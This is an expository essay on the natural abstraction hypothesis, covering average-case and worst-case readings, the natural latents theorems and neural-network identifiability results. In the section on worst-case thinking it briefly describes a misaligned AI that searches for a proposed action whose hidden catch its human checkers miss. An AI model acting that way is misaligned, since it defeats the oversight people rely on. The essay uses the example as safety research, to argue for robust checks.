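# Average-case and worst-case claims that different learners form the same abstractions

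## What is claimed, and for which learners and inputs

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that different minds that have to predict the same world come to summarise it with much the same concepts. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what people want), has been developing it since about 2020. He uses "abstraction" to mean a summary of a system that drops most of the detail and keeps what is useful for prediction, such as "tree" or "temperature". The conjecture matters in practice because it covers both humans and machines. If it is right, someone who learns to read the inside of a neural network should find familiar concepts there; otherwise, the network may predict the world very well using concepts that no human has.

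A standard example is a box of gas. The molecules collide constantly, and each collision multiplies an observer's uncertainty about their velocities, so the observer soon knows nothing about where any one molecule is going. The observer can still know the few quantities that collisions leave unchanged, which are the total energy (from which the temperature follows), the number of molecules and the volume of the box. Anyone predicting the state of the gas a little later can do no better than to use these quantities. Wentworth's *The Plan* (2025) extends this point to every observer. A human, an alien and a superintelligence would all have the same few numbers to work with, however different their minds were, because the information is lost in the gas itself.

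This looks correct for the gas, but it describes only the information available to an observer. An observer could store the temperature in a form that nobody else can read, or take no interest in gases. The argument also doesn't cover a box where someone has just opened a valve and collisions have not yet brought the gas to equilibrium. So even here one can ask which observers and which boxes the claim covers.

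Wentworth uses softer words when he states the hypothesis in general. In the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), he spoke of "a lot of different minds" converging on roughly the same abstractions. The host, Daniel Filan, asked what counted as a lot and which class of agents he meant, and Wentworth answered that the mathematics did not address that yet. He also allowed that some human concepts might sometimes miss the natural boundaries.

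### Four claims about convergence

Lang, Chan and Jenner (2023) wrote *Natural Abstractions*, a long outside account of Wentworth's work, and checked their understanding of it with him. They call the part about convergence the universality hypothesis and divide it into four claims.

- Claim 1a: most cognitive systems learn subsets of the same abstractions. One learner may track the gear's speed and another its mass or temperature, but none of them tracks the thermal motion of one particular atom in it.
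- Claim 1b: the abstractions that most systems use form a roughly discrete set. A learner could in principle track a weighted sum of the gear's speed and its temperature, and by sliding the weights one gets a continuous family of such mixtures. The claim is that learners use speed and temperature and leave the mixtures alone.
- Claim 1c: most general-purpose systems can learn the same abstractions. Somebody who has never seen snow lacks the concept, but picks it up from a few examples on first meeting it.
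- Claim 1d: humans and machine-learning models both belong to the class of systems in question. The converse is no part of the claim, since there may be natural abstractions that humans do not use.

This leaves a good deal open. Lang and colleagues write "many cognitive systems" in their summary and "most" in the claims themselves, and a reviewer of the post later took the claim to be about all minds. They acknowledge that the class of systems is not yet clear. Wentworth's working guess, as they report it, was "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures", which would take in brains and neural networks and perhaps much else. Claim 1c concerns what a system is able to learn, so two systems could satisfy it and still have quite different concepts at the moment someone compares them. And as of 2023, they noted, no theorem implied any form of universality. (Later work on natural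 latents, a mathematical version of the idea, does give a guarantee for a whole class of learners.)

None of the four claims refers to inputs. The closest thing is a remark about what makes an abstraction good. An engineer who models a computer chip by its voltages and ignores the electrons will usually predict its behaviour almost as well as if she had tracked every electron. Sometimes the abstraction leaks and the prediction fails, but Lang and colleagues expect this to be rare for good abstractions. That is an expectation about the average case, so it gives no assurance about a chip that an attacker has tampered with to make the abstraction leak.

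The hypothesis has to restrict which learners it covers, because good performance alone cannot force two learners to share recognisable concepts. Wentworth pointed out on the AXRP podcast that a system could encrypt its inputs, decrypt its outputs, and have what looks like noise in the middle, while still behaving optimally. He expects the extra pressure towards shared concepts to come from the way evolution and training favour solutions that keep working when the data or the parameters change a little. If he is right, every learner that a process of this kind would produce may be about the right class, but the hypothesis then depends on how such processes behave.

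Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed a closely related hypothesis about machine learning in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They suggest that neural networks with different objectives, data and modalities (such as images or text) are converging on a shared statistical model of reality in their representations, the internal activity that encodes an input. They expect larger models and more varied data and tasks to increase this convergence.

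Huh and colleagues also alternate between "most" and "all". They connect their proposal to what earlier researchers called the Anna Karenina scenario, in which all well-performing networks represent the world in the same way. Their measurements are averages of similarity over sampled data, which cannot by themselves establish anything about all networks or all inputs. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) re-examines how much similarity those averages show, which is under discussion.

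### Average case and worst case

The terms for this difference come from the analysis of algorithms. An algorithm performs better on some inputs than on others, so ranking two algorithms requires summarizing each one's performance as a single number. *Beyond Worst-Case Analysis* (Roughgarden, 2018) defines worst-case analysis as using the algorithm's poorest performance on any input of a given size. Insertion sort beats merge sort on a list that is already in order, but its worst-case running time grows as n², compared with n log n for merge sort, so merge sort is better by this standard. Average-case analysis uses the expected performance under a given probability distribution over inputs. A worst-case guarantee is attractive because the user doesn't need to know which inputs will occur.

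Average-case and worst-case standards can both mislead. The simplex method routinely solves linear programs (problems of optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints) with millions of variables, but in 1972 Klee and Minty constructed linear programs on which it takes exponential time. Judged only by its worst case, simplex is therefore worse than the ellipsoid method, although it is much faster in practice.

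Roughgarden illustrates the opposite failure with a puzzle about networks. Someone tosses a coin for each pair of points to decide whether to link them, then picks a group of points and links all its members to one another. The task is to find the group. If the group is big enough, returning the points with the most links succeeds with high probability on networks made in exactly this way. There is no reason to trust this method on any other networks, and Roughgarden calls such solutions brittle.

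A claim can fall between average-case and worst-case by describing a property that real inputs have and proving something about every input with that property. Consider a cache, a small fast memory that must throw out one page of data whenever it needs room for another. Whatever fixed rule it uses to choose that page, some sequence of requests will miss the cache every time. Real programs, however, tend to request pages they used recently. Suppose that any w consecutive requests involve at most about √w different pages. Then the usual rule, which throws out the page that has gone unused the longest, misses at most about 1% of requests with a cache of 10,000 pages. This is still a worst-case guarantee, but over a restricted set of inputs, and a believable worst-case version of the natural abstraction hypothesis would probably have to take the same form.

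### A disagreement score

To keep the versions of the hypothesis apart it helps to have something to measure. Take two learners, A and B, and an input x, which might be an image, a sentence or a gear. Each learner encodes x internally, as a(x) in one case and b(x) in the other. A translation T is a function that turns A's encoding into B's. Choose the translation that works best overall, fix it, and define the disagreement score as the error that remains on x:

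D(A,B,x) = distance between T(a(x)) and b(x),

on a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is as wrong as the translation can be. (Convergence needs translation in both directions, so let D be the larger of the two errors.)

The translation has to stay fixed while x varies. If it could change with each input, it could always give the right answer, and the score would mean nothing. The translation must also be feasible to compute. Lang and colleagues give the extreme case of a one-way permutation, a scrambling that is easy to apply and infeasible to undo. The scrambled and unscrambled versions contain exactly the same information, so two learners that held one each would agree perfectly by a purely information-theoretic standard. But an engineer who had only the scrambled version could not feasibly recover the other.

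Given D, the claim has four readings. Below, E stands for an average, max for the largest value, and ε for a small tolerance.

| Reading | Condition | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Average over learners and inputs | E over A, B and x of D(A,B,x) ≤ ε | Widespread disagreement between ordinary learners on ordinary data |
| Every learner, average input | For every A and B in the class: E over x of D(A,B,x) ≤ ε | One pair of learners in the class that disagree on much ordinary data |
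| Typical learner, every input | E over A and B of [max over x of D(A,B,x)] ≤ ε | A search that finds a bad input for a fair share of pairs |
| Every learner, every input | max over A, B and x of D(A,B,x) ≤ ε | One pair and one input |

An average-case claim averages over a reference distribution of inputs, such as the photographs in a particular dataset, and over whatever mixture of architectures and training runs the researcher samples learners from. A worst-case claim is about every input and every learner within a stated set of inputs and a stated class of learners. These limits are needed because hardly anyone expects two learners to agree about every possible grid of coloured pixels, nearly all of which look like static.

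If every pair of learners agrees on every input, then all the weaker conditions hold too, provided the averages run over the same learners and inputs. But neither "every learner, average input" nor "typical learner, every input" implies the other. Any two learners in a class might disagree on a few inputs and agree on the rest, which satisfies only the first condition. If nearly all pairs agree on every input but one network disagrees with the others on half the data, only the second condition holds.

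For the typical learner, the condition in the table takes the maximum over inputs inside the average over learners, so the adversary can study a particular pair before choosing an input. This is stricter than making the adversary choose without seeing the learners. An adversary who has studied a pair may find an input that divides that pair and no other, but one who has not might find nothing that works against most learners.

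D can also vary across a single learner's concepts, being small for some and large for others. Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, writes that if natural abstraction basically works, "the bulk of human concepts" carry over faithfully into a strong AI's way of modelling things. He contrasts this with the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI alignment, whom he takes to expect alien concepts "at least in the places which matter". Wentworth puts the probability that Yudkowsky is right at roughly 10–20%. But the two descriptions are compatible. If 9,990 of 10,000 human concepts translated well, and "harm" and "consent" were among the ten that did not, the bulk of human concepts would carry over, but this would not help a designer who needed an AI to respect consent.

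### What a small average rules out

Suppose the average disagreement D between two networks is 0.001 over the reference distribution. Because D is never negative, this average limits how often D can be large. If D were 0.5 or more on a fraction p of inputs, those inputs would contribute at least 0.5 × p to the average, so p can be at most 0.002, or 0.2% of inputs. More generally, by Markov's inequality, the fraction of inputs where D is at least t, for any positive t, is at most the average divided by t. This bound requires no assumptions about the networks and is useful for many purposes.

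If the two networks also disagree completely (D = 1) on a region of inputs with a probability of one in a million, that region adds only 0.000001 to the average. The average rises from 0.001 to about 0.001001, a change too small to distinguish from noise in almost any experiment. A test on 10,000 random inputs has about a 1% chance of including even one from the region, and a 95% chance would require about three million inputs. To rule out the region from the average alone, one would have to show that the average was below 0.000001, a thousandth of the figure the researchers found.

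How much such a region matters depends on how inputs arrive. If they are drawn at random from the reference distribution, a system that handles a hundred million inputs a day will receive about a hundred from the region. If someone is looking for the region, how often it comes up has little to do with its probability under that distribution.

The same arithmetic applies to learners. If disagreement averages 0.001 over pairs of networks and inputs, at most 0.2% of the pairs of networks can have an average disagreement of 0.5 or more across inputs. A very rare network could still disagree with all the others about nearly everything.

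### Reasons for assuming the worst

AI safety researchers often argue as though the worst case will happen. Shlegeris (2021), in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, pointed out that they have several different reasons for doing this and tend not to distinguish between them.

The reason most relevant to rare regions is that something may be optimising against you. Shlegeris imagines ten clever people who check a misaligned AI's proposed actions for hidden catches. The AI will look for an action whose catch they miss, so they are not safe just because such actions are a tiny fraction of all possible actions. He writes that anyone who rejects this conclusion has to show that there is no adversarial selection, or that the bad actions do not exist or are too hard to find.

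Another reason to consider the worst case is to find a general solution. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. They know this is usually false, but a scheme that is secure against a constant eavesdropper is also secure against an occasional one, and the reverse does not hold. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) takes a similar approach. Its report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, on how to get an AI to disclose what it knows, uses a game in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" tries to construct a case where it works poorly. The report's stated aim is a solution for the worst case.

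Shlegeris lists other reasons, some of which are not really about worst cases. One might think that most of the models a training process could produce are bad, so an ordinary one would be too, and the argument should then be about frequencies. One might think disaster unlikely but still work on the bad scenarios because effort makes the most difference there. Or one might want to prevent a hundred individually improbable failures because together they are not so improbable. He reports Mary Phuong's suggestion to divide the whole list into reasons to believe that things will go badly and reasons to direct effort at the cases where they do. This division is useful for the natural abstraction hypothesis because only reasons of the first kind are evidence that learners will disagree.

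Shlegeris himself partly makes the case that worst-case assurance is too demanding. Stochastic gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters during training, does not specifically search for dangerous models. If dangerous models exist but are rare among those that training might produce, the concern should depend on how rare they are, and their existence alone is no cause for alarm. Roughgarden makes a similar complaint about worst-case analysis in general. It implicitly assumes Murphy's law, with an adversary who picks the input after seeing the algorithm, and he finds this "rather paranoid" outside cryptography. One could add that two people would also fail the strictest test, since some blurred photograph will always look like a dog to one of them and a rug to the other, yet people can still communicate about dogs.

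These replies seem stronger for learners than for inputs. Training picks a network more or less at random from the possible ones, so an average over learners is often the relevant quantity, unless a developer trains many networks and keeps whichever passes some test, because the test then determines which network is used. Inputs to a system in use come from people and other programs, and some are chosen to produce a particular result. The argument for a worst-case requirement therefore depends mainly on who or what chooses the inputs, and it can be strong for one use of a shared concept and weak for another.

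### What would count against the hypothesis

Supporters and critics of the hypothesis have not agreed on which learners and inputs it covers, so they also disagree about what would refute it. Everyone accepts some failures to share a concept, such as a learner with a black-and-white camera not forming the concept of blue. Huh and colleagues accept that models with different senses may be unable to reach identical representations, since touch can convey the shapes in a scene but not its colours. Lang and colleagues make a similar allowance for a person who has never seen snow.

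Critics answer that the claim allows too many exceptions, since learners may form different concepts whenever their sensors, surroundings, memory limits or goals differ. If all these exceptions are allowed, the claim is only that learners who are alike in all relevant respects will form similar concepts, which few people would deny.

The most contested point is whether the claims hold for learners with different goals. One critic imagines two learners, identical except for their goals, that play on a six-by-six grid of pixels they can turn black or white. One scores points for a black top half and a white bottom half, and the other for a white rim around a black inner square. If their memory is limited, the first will come to think in terms of halves and the second in terms of rim and square, even though their grids and senses are the same. A defender can reply that once both play on the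 same board, each needs the other's concepts to predict what the other will do. That seems right for learners who share a world and have reason to watch each other. But a defender who makes this reply concedes that the concepts came from the players' goals and that nothing in the grid itself determined them.

Wentworth has described what he would accept as a sign of failure for human words. People would be confused whenever they used a word with each other, because no two of them had quite the same concept. When Filan pointed out on AXRP that people once classed whales as fish, Wentworth did not count this as a failure, because whales lie at the edge of two overlapping clusters and share many properties with both. Claim 1b offers another test, since the abstractions would not be discrete if learners turned out to track mixtures of speed and temperature in all proportions. In 2023 Lang and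 colleagues found it worrying that Wentworth's project had yet to produce a major experiment, given that he regarded the hypothesis as mainly empirical.

Part of the disagreement comes from reading the hypothesis in different ways. The two pixel players refute the claim that every learner forms the same abstractions on the average input, for any class of learners that includes both, but they are little evidence against a claim about the average over learners. It is legitimate to exclude them because their goals differ, but the hypothesis then covers only learners with similar goals, and people hoped to avoid assuming that an AI's goals will resemble ours.

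## A theorem that covers every learner in a class

The two pixel players show how hard it is to say which learners the hypothesis covers without mentioning their goals. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) defines a class of learners without referring to goals. Learners in this class make the same predictions about two parts of the world, and each has a latent variable (a quantity in its model that it doesn't observe directly) that explains why the two parts are correlated. The paper works out when one such learner can be sure that its own latent is a function of another's, whatever latent the other uses.

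### Two agents and two observables

Alice and Bob are Bayesian learners, so each has a probability distribution over what it might observe. The observables X1 and X2 could be two series of rolls of the same die, or the states of two separate chunks of gas. Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of X1 and X2. Their latent variables, U for Alice and V for Bob, may still be completely different, because models with different internal structures can make identical predictions.

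A latent *mediates* between the observables if they are independent given its value:

P(X1, X2 | V) = P(X1 | V) × P(X2 | V).

If nobody knows the bias of a die, a first run with many sixes makes sixes more likely in the second. Someone who knows the bias learns nothing about the second run from the first, so the bias mediates. When a latent V mediates only approximately, the error is the mutual information I(X1; X2 | V), the average number of bits that one observable still conveys about the other to someone who knows V. The paper writes this error as a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

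A latent is *redundant* if either observable alone determines it, so that U = f1(X1) = f2(X2) for some functions f1 and f2. In a photograph of a bicycle, for instance, several small patches each show the bicycle's colour. The error here is the larger of the conditional entropies H(U | X1) and H(U | X2), which measure how many bits of uncertainty about U remain, on average, after seeing X1 or X2 respectively.

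Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets both conditions a natural latent. Temperature is approximately a natural latent for a gas in equilibrium, because every chunk gives nearly the same reading and the molecular details of distant chunks are nearly independent given that reading. The complete state of one chunk would also mediate, but nobody could work it out from the other chunk. Whether the gas is hotter than 50°C is redundant, but it leaves most of the correlation between the chunks unexplained.

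### Theorem 1

Theorem 1 states that if V mediates between X1 and X2, and U is redundant, then V determines U. Intuitively, anything the two observables share has to go through V. Each observable contains U, so V must contain it too.

The proof attaches one copy of U to X1 and another to X2. X1 and X2 are independent given V, and each determines its copy of U, so the two copies are also independent given V. But the copies are the same quantity, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant. So for any given value of V, U can take only one value.

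With approximate conditions the errors add up:

H(U | V) ≤ mediation error + 2 × redundancy error.

Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams of which variables depend on which. A reader of the paper later gave an alternative proof in the language of information theory, and the bound follows from two inequalities of that kind:

H(U | V) ≤ I(U; X1 | V) + H(U | X1)

I(U; X1 | V) ≤ I(X1; X2 | V) + H(U | X2)

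The first inequality holds because someone who knows V and X1 has at most H(U | X1) bits of uncertainty left about U, so X1 must have removed the rest. The second holds because the information X1 adds about U can't exceed the information it adds about X2 plus the part of U missing from X2. Adding the two inequalities gives the bound, with a separate redundancy error for each observable.

### Theorem 2

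Now suppose that Alice's latent U also mediates. By Theorem 2, she can guarantee that U is a function of V, whichever mediating latent V Bob uses, if and only if U is a natural latent.

The "if" direction is just Theorem 1. For "only if", notice that Bob may use X1 itself as his latent, because X1 trivially mediates: someone who knows it exactly has nothing left to learn about it from X2. Alice's guarantee has to cover this Bob, so U must be a function of X1. Bob might equally have used X2, so U must be a function of X2 too, and together these two requirements are the redundancy condition. (Alice's latent has to mediate by assumption. Otherwise she could choose a constant, which is a function of anything and tells her nothing.)

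The "only if" half therefore relies on a rather strange Bob, who memorises one observable in full and summarises nothing. If the class contained only learners that compress what they see, latents that aren't natural might also translate. Wentworth and Lorell claim only that their conditions are the most general "absent further constraints". For the "if" half, the breadth of the class is an advantage, because the result holds for any Bob whose latent mediates, however strange he is.

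The guarantee also applies in only one direction. If Bob's latent is the complete state of one chunk of gas and Alice's is the gas's temperature, she can calculate the temperature from his latent, but he can't recover the state of the molecules from hers. Convergence requires translation in both directions, which the theorem guarantees only when both latents are natural.

### Every learner, but the average input

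If all the errors are exactly zero, the theorem is a worst-case result for inputs as well as learners. For each Bob in the class there is one fixed function that gives the right value of U on every input that the agents consider possible (strictly, with probability 1).

When the errors are above zero, the result still covers every Bob whose mediation error is within the stated limit. But H(U | V) and the errors that bound it are averages over inputs, so this is the "every learner, average input" reading. The reference distribution is the one that Alice and Bob share.

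The post *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* leaves open whether a small conditional entropy implies that some function of V gives U correctly with high probability. A standard inequality shows that it does. Always guessing the most likely value of U given V produces errors on at most a fraction H(U | V)/2 of inputs, with entropy in bits. This usefully limits how often translation fails, but only weakly limits which inputs it fails on. If U differed from its usual value on one input in a million, and V contained no information about when this happened, the entropy would rise by only about 0.00002 bits.

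### The coin example

Wentworth and Lorell give a numerical example. Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The coin's bias is V, and it mediates exactly because the two batches are independent given the bias. The median of the first batch is U.

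The first batch determines U exactly. The second batch usually, but not always, has the same median. Summing over all possible pairs of head counts gives a redundancy error of about 0.058 bits. Theorem 1 then guarantees that the bias determines Carol's median to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Counting the two redundancy errors separately halves this to 0.058, since one of them is zero. The true figure is lower still, at about 0.041 bits by a normal approximation.

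All of these are small compared with the one bit of uncertainty in a fair toss, but they are averages over coins with very different biases. A coin with a bias of 0.6 will give a majority of tails less than once in a billion batches, so its bias practically determines the median. For a coin with a bias of exactly 0.5, the two majorities are equally likely, and knowing the bias doesn't help predict the median. Coins with a bias between 0.47 and 0.53 are 6% of the total and contribute over 90% of the 0.041 bits. Wentworth and Lorell check their own figure in much the same way. They estimate the bias to within about 0.03 either way from 1,000 flips, so around 6% of coins should leave about one bit of uncertainty each, or 0.06 bits on average across all coins.

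Suppose Carol gets only fair coins. Translating from the bias to the median is then always guesswork, but the theorem still holds because it averages over coins with random biases. Anyone who sees a bias of 0.5 can at least tell that the median is unpredictable, but the bound doesn't require such a warning. It also allows cases where V strongly indicates the wrong value of U, as long as they are rare enough.

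### Whether there is a natural latent to find

The theorem helps Alice only if a natural latent exists. In a table with a row for each value of X1 and a column for each value of X2, an exact natural latent requires the possible combinations to fall into separate blocks that share no row or column, with X1 and X2 independent within each block. The natural latent is then the label of the block. If noise gives every combination even a slight probability, all the blocks merge into one and the label carries no information.

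*Two Classical Answers to "What Do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) relates this to two older measures of common information. Gács and Körner's measure is the most information that two people could extract identically if each saw only one variable. Wyner's is the least information that a latent must contain to make the variables independent. An exact natural latent can exist only if the two measures are equal, and for most distributions they aren't. So the version of the theorem that covers every input will seldom apply to noisy measurements of the world, and in practice one has to use the average-case version.

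*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) studies how good an approximate natural latent can be, and solves the case of two normally distributed measurements with correlation ρ. If a latent explains all of the correlation, then at least one of the two measurements, taken alone, misses at least ½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits of what both together would reveal about the latent. This minimum loss rises towards half a bit as the measurements become more alike, and drops to zero only when they are identical. The same half-bit loss occurs when the latent is the bias of a die and the measurements are two equally long runs of rolls. The second run doubles the data, which halves the variance of the estimate and adds half a bit of information, however long the runs are.

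A loss of half a bit matters more when the measurements share less information. At ρ = 0.5 they share only about 0.21 bits, which is less than the missing part, 0.29 bits. When nearly identical measurements share ten bits, losing half a bit is minor, and the loss falls to about a hundredth of a bit if the latent may leave two of those ten bits unexplained.

It was also unclear whether Wentworth and Lorell's definition was too strict. The March 2025 version of *Natural Latents* used a looser, "stochastic" kind of natural latent, which may contain random noise. It guaranteed only that Bob's latent would contain all the information about the observables that Alice's did, not that it would determine the value of Alice's latent. The September version requires a "deterministic" latent, which each observable nearly determines. This stricter requirement would lose no generality if a comparably good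 deterministic natural latent existed whenever an approximate stochastic one did.

In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell published a claimed proof of this, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, with errors at most about nine times as large. One step replaced the latent with a fresh value sampled using only one of the observables, and relied on an earlier result that this "resampling" multiplies the redundancy errors by at most a fixed factor. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then found that the earlier result was false. Its proof used an approximation that fails when some probabilities are close to zero, and they found cases with nearly all the probability on one outcome where the factor has no upper limit. Theorems 1 and 2 don't use this step, so the mistake doesn't affect them.

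A year later Lorell proved the existence claim in a different way, using language models to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The constant was 1,771 instead of nine. Others have since reduced it to 96, and it can't go below about 1.95. Even at 96 the result is hard to use, because guaranteeing a deterministic latent with a total error of 0.1 bits would require a stochastic latent with errors totalling about 0.001 bits.

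### What Bob's latent has to explain

To belong to the class, Bob must have a latent that accounts for everything that links the two observables. This has to hold very precisely, but only in his own model, so he can be wrong about the world and still belong.

Suppose X1 and X2 each contain the same 1,000 random bits and Bob's latent records 999 of them. His mediation error is one bit, and he has explained 99.9% of what the observables share. If Alice's concept is the bit he left out, his latent contains no information about it. This is consistent with Theorem 1, which bounds her uncertainty at one bit, because her concept is only one bit. The theorem therefore can't rule out that most human concepts carry over to an AI but "consent" does not, unless one can show that the AI's latent leaves almost nothing unexplained.

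Bob could also meet the condition by simulating every molecule. Temperature is a function of the molecular state, so the theorem applies, but it establishes only that the information is there. Bob might make all his predictions without ever working out a temperature. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a system with limited room for intermediate results should tend to use a natural latent, because it contains no more information than any other mediator. They offer this as an intuition about optimised systems and don't prove it.

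### The choice of variables

Alice and Bob also have to divide what they observe into X1 and X2 in the same way. Two years before the paper, Lang and colleagues objected in *Natural Abstractions* that this division can determine whether there is any redundancy to find. They imagine two particles whose positions are either both positive or both negative. If we describe the system by the two positions, we can read the shared sign off either particle. But we could equally describe the same system by the particles' centre of mass and the distance between them, and then the sign appears only in the centre of mass, so it is no longer redundant.

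Wentworth replied that physics supplies a preferred division. Causes act locally and sensors are in particular places, so a learner has little reason to use variables that mix distant regions of space. One critic objected that describing a large group of particles by its centre of mass seems reasonable. Wentworth's argument looks sound for animals and robots with cameras. Its implications are less clear for a system that learns from text, which has no obvious equivalent of a region of space.

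Even when everyone agrees on the variables, Wentworth and Lorell's bound depends on how they are grouped. The bound grows with the number of observables, so it is poor if 1,000 rolls of a die are treated as 1,000 separate observables. Treating the first 500 rolls as one observable, X1, and the rest as another, X2, gives a much better bound.

### A translation that nobody can compute

Lang and colleagues' objection about one-way permutations gives a counterexample to any practical reading of Theorem 2. Suppose Alice has an exact natural latent U and Bob's latent is V = g(U), where g is a permutation that nobody can feasibly invert. V then mediates exactly, and both observables determine it, so Bob meets every condition in the paper. The function from V back to U exists, as the theorem states, but Alice cannot feasibly compute it, and she and Bob may disagree completely as measured by the disagreement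 score.

Wentworth agreed with the objection and said that encoding had become his main focus. Lang and colleagues thought the results might mostly carry over to a version of information theory that allows for limited computation, though possibly with important changes. One can also doubt that evolution or training would ever produce a learner like this Bob. That doubt seems reasonable, but it relies on an assumption about how learners come about, which the theorem was supposed to make unnecessary.

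### Agreement that is only approximate

Theorems 1 and 2 tolerate small errors in mediation and redundancy, but Wentworth has acknowledged that they don't always tolerate small errors in the remaining assumption, that Alice and Bob make the same predictions. This limitation matters a lot for humans and AI, since a more capable system will presumably predict some things better than people do.

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives the counterexample. A channel takes in a million random bits and puts out a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost certain that it is unrelated noise, but each gives the other's theory a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁰. The KL divergence between their predictions is therefore only about 50 bits in either direction. The message itself is a natural latent for Alice, while the empty latent is natural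 for Bob because he expects almost no correlation between input and output. Both latents satisfy the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit, but they differ by a million bits. With longer messages and smaller probabilities, this gap can grow exponentially in the divergence.

This is possible because the error is averaged. When the output matches the input, Bob's empty latent leaves a million bits of agreement unexplained, but he expects a match only once in 2⁵⁰ times, so it adds almost nothing to his average error. Anyone can see the two latents differ by showing the pair a matching input and output.

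The post discusses several ways around the problem. One is to use a different measure of closeness, since a 50-bit divergence allows two agents to hold opposite theories of the same channel. Another is to select a particular natural latent by resampling the observables. In the example, Alice and Bob then agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of the latent implies about the channel. A general bound of this sort exists, but it gets worse as the number of variables grows. Wentworth also points to a version of the theory in which agents weigh hypotheses by the length of the shortest program that generates the data. That version avoids the problem, although one reader objected that its agents still have to see the same data.

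Some readers of *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* doubted that this was a defect, arguing that a short paper that decides between two theories of the brain can rightly change how a neuroscientist divides up the subject, even though it contains few bits compared with a brain. Another comment was that two networks trained on slightly different data, or a network and a person, are probably not related in the way that Alice and Bob are here. That may well be true, but it is a claim about actual learners, which the theorem can't settle.

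## Networks that predict alike and represent differently

The theorem about natural latents assumes that two learners make the same predictions, and small departures from this can invalidate its conclusion. Two trained neural networks almost never predict exactly alike, but researchers can inspect them to check whether similar predictions come with similar representations. The theory of identifiability is about how far a model's outputs determine its internals. Outputs never fully determine a network's parameters, since swapping two neurons together with their connections changes the parameters but not the outputs. Two networks with the same outputs might still have the same representations, apart from some simple transformation.

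### Exactly equal predictions

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved a result of this kind for a large family of models that includes GPT-2, GPT-3 and many image classifiers. Each of these models turns an input x into a list of M numbers, its embedding f(x). It also has a list of M numbers for every possible label y, the unembedding g(y). In a language model, x is the text so far and the labels are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next. The probability of a label depends on the inner product f(x)·g(y), which is large when the two vectors are long and point in similar directions:

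p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / [sum over all labels y′ of exp(f(x)·g(y′))].

Doubling every embedding and halving every unembedding leaves all the inner products unchanged, so predictions don't completely determine the embeddings. Multiplying the embeddings by any invertible matrix also preserves the inner products, as long as the unembeddings undergo the opposite change. According to the theorem, if two models with the same M give every label the same probability on every input, their embeddings can differ only by such a matrix, so f(x) = A f′(x) for a single invertible matrix A and all x.

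The proof starts by dividing the probabilities of two labels, which cancels the sum at the bottom of the formula. Taking logarithms gives

f(x)·[g(y₁) − g(y₀)] = f′(x)·[g′(y₁) − g′(y₀)].

Each further label adds another equation, and M independent equations are enough to calculate f(x) from f′(x). The theorem therefore has a diversity condition, which requires M + 1 labels with M linearly independent differences between them, meaning that no difference is a combination of the others. The embeddings must also span all M dimensions. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions, so it easily meets the diversity condition.

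This agreement holds on every input, and the translation is a matrix, which is quick to compute, so two such models could not differ by a one-way permutation in this layer. But the theorem applies only to the last layer before the output. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works out every way for a two-layer linear network, in which each layer just multiplies by a matrix, to solve a task perfectly. The hidden layer can be almost arbitrary, and in one perfect solution the hidden representations of a set of items form the shape of an elephant.

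Braun and colleagues also found that networks have to represent the items in a way that reflects the task if they tolerate noise in their parameters, but not if they only tolerate noise in their inputs or do well on new data. Wentworth expects different learners to share concepts partly because training favours solutions that survive small changes in the data or the parameters. In these simple networks, only robustness to changes in the parameters seems to support that expectation.

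*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two networks' outputs match exactly and their later layers also barely stretch or shrink distances, their hidden representations are the same up to a rotation, a reflection and a shift, plus a small error. The bound on that error holds for practically every input. However, the result applies to models that have reached the best possible loss on unlimited data, and the condition on distances is hard to test in a real network.

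### Nearly equal predictions

Models can make nearly equal predictions, as measured by KL divergence, and still have very different representations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved this in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* by constructing pairs of models whose average KL divergence is arbitrarily small but whose embeddings remain far from matching under any linear map.

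Suppose a classifier has two-dimensional embeddings. Each label's unembedding is an arrow of length ρ from the centre of a circle, and the embeddings of that label's inputs cluster around the arrow. Shuffling the arrows, so that "dog" might get the direction that "ship" had, and moving each cluster with its arrow gives a second classifier. Each embedding keeps its length and its angle to its own label's arrow, but the neighbouring clusters change. For some shuffles, no matrix turns the first arrangement into the second.

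Each input's inner product with its own arrow exceeds its inner products with the other arrows by a margin proportional to ρ. As ρ grows and all the arrows lengthen, both classifiers' probability for that arrow's label therefore approaches 1, and the probabilities of all other labels shrink exponentially. The classifiers still disagree about those other labels, but the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities grows at most in proportion to ρ. KL divergence multiplies this logarithm by the probability itself, which shrinks faster than the logarithm can grow, so the divergence tends to zero. The embeddings stay fixed because they don't depend on ρ.

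In a simulated pair of networks, raising ρ from 3 to 18 cut the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation between their embeddings never rose above 0.001. This correlation is 1 if two sets of embeddings are linear functions of each other and 0 if they have no linear relation.

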